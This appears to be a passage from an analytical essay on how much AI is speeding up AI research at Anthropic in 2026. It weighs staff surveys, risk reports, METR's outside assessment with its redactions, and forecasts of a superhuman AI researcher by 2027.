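Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. In one version, they counted all the computing each company used for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per researcher, as one would expect if computing and researchers are good substitutes. They estimated σ at about 2.6 in this version.

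The other version measured computing by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive. The companies did not respond by relying more on labor, and the estimate of σ was about zero.

The two estimates conflict because they assume different things about how large an experiment must be to be useful. The first is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small models, and the second is closer if they have to test at nearly full size. In the second case, Eth and Davidson's reply is also much weaker, because efficiency gains would go into larger experiments instead of more of them. Karpathy's agent found changes on a 12-layer model that also helped a 24-layer one, which suggests that small experiments can be informative, but both models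 were tiny by commercial standards. On TasteVal's tasks, which fit on one GPU, the best model needed less than half as much computing as the experts, which shows that good judgment can save computing at that scale.

The data are also limited because they cover only four companies, none of which had AI that could replace a researcher during those years. A company with a million automated researchers might find ways to save computing that no company had a reason to look for in 2020.

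### What Anthropic reported about its own staff

A company that already uses strong agents should show some sign of this feedback. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and the simplest measure is the amount of code its engineers merge. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude now writes it. The company added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

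Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a lower figure from a staff survey, in which employees estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as without AI. In Greenblatt's formula, four times the labor on the same chips makes progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. But employees may have been thinking mainly of the tasks they give to Claude. If those tasks are half of their work and the rest takes as long as before, employees are only 1.6 times as productive overall, and progress is about 1.3 times as fast.

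Surveys like this also have familiar weaknesses. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and doubts about how well calibrated such estimates are. Employees can't observe how much they would have done without AI, and they may count work they would never have bothered to do by hand.

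In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic looked beyond individual productivity to the pace of research as a whole, and described a considerable but less than twofold speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

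The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when AI is a plausible cause of the speedup and progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer a number slightly below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

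### Tests from outside

In September 2026, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and a test of how well a model judges conceptual arguments.

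Task results like these can show what an agent can do, but not directly how much faster a company works. An agent may speed up a small training script by several percent without helping with the parts of a large training run that slow researchers down. METR drafted the summary and took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved it.

METR rated the later Claude Mythos 5.2 well above Fable 5.1 but thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR staff have since warned that such tests are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

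### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The most detailed outside estimate comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

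Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing this with its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3.

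The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier numbers were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, and METR is unsure how well the scores reflect ability in real work. An index point also has no natural size, so the choice of measure can greatly affect how much progress appears to speed up. On TasteVal, the same models' progress sped up sharply on one measure and hardly at all on another.

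Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to estimate whether gains feed back strongly enough to sustain themselves.

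Two events during the process also bear on METR's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion on that question. One METR team member was offered a job at Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How much of it comes from AI

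METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the faster progress of late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this overlooks the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, as opposed to training its final models. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to match. Tadepalli estimates that including the growth in computing power for experiments cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

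Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI doubles the effective labor and the company doubles its research computing, progress doubles. On a log scale, labor contributes 55% of that gain and computing the other 45%. If METR's 80% combines the two, the part that comes from AI's labor is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%.

The extra computing might count as AI's contribution when estimating how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, because the company would have had less reason to buy the chips. It shouldn't count when asking whether software gains can sustain themselves, because that part of the loop stops when the company can't get more chips. The distinction also affects policy. Tadepalli argues that the result favors rules that restrict research computing, while Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on computing power would be much less useful in an explosion driven by software alone.

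METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". Most of the speed-up therefore probably comes from people working with AI. The self-improvement condition concerns agents that can continue without people, so even a firm estimate of twofold progress wouldn't show that the product is above 1.

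Whether the speed-up keeps growing is more informative than its size. If the feedback product is below 1, progress rises to a new steady pace, but if it is above 1, the pace keeps rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. METR's assessment counts against the idea that agents are about to run out of easy gains, but it is a judgment about the near future, and much of the evidence for it is not public.

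### The forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate quickly changed some prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", published an update five days later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. The figure matches 80% of a doubling on a log scale:

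2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The uncertainty in METR's two numbers carries over to this estimate. The same formula gives 1.4 with Tadepalli's argument and the 44% share from the example above. It gives 1.2 if Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times its old rate and AI's share is 80%, and 2.4 if progress is three times the old rate.

In the update, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Before METR's report, even the most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and acknowledge that their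 modeling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Their earlier work suggests why they are so confident. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to forecast the automation of coding from the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up, estimated how long the excess takes to double and extended the trend. A forecast of overall progress made this way depends surprisingly little on today's speed-up. If the speed-up is 1.7 and the excess of 0.7 doubles every six months, the speed-up reaches 6.6 in 18 months. If the true excess is only half as large, the speed-up reaches 6.6 just six months later.

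The forecast is much more sensitive to whether the doubling continues. Assuming that it will means assuming that gains will keep feeding back at least as strongly as they do now, so a trend fitted to the speed-up can't be independent evidence for that assumption. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, provided the acceleration compounds.

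Ege Erdil, who helped estimate r for Stockfish and other software, expects a slower course. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Erdil gave the main reasons in the 2025 essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Software has improved while computing power has grown rapidly, and Erdil doubts that it would keep improving as fast if a company added only researchers, human or artificial. Skills such as carrying out long, unfamiliar projects may also need far more computing power and data than the abstract reasoning at which AI already excels. On this view, automating research increases the supply of researchers, but computing power and data still take years to expand.

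Erdil's estimates of r are consistent with either outcome. The best-supported estimate, for Stockfish, is only about one standard error below 1, and most of the other software estimates are above 1. A 20% chance within about two years is also substantial. Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree less about whether AI is speeding up research now than about what happens when a company has plenty of capable agents but too few chips to test their ideas.
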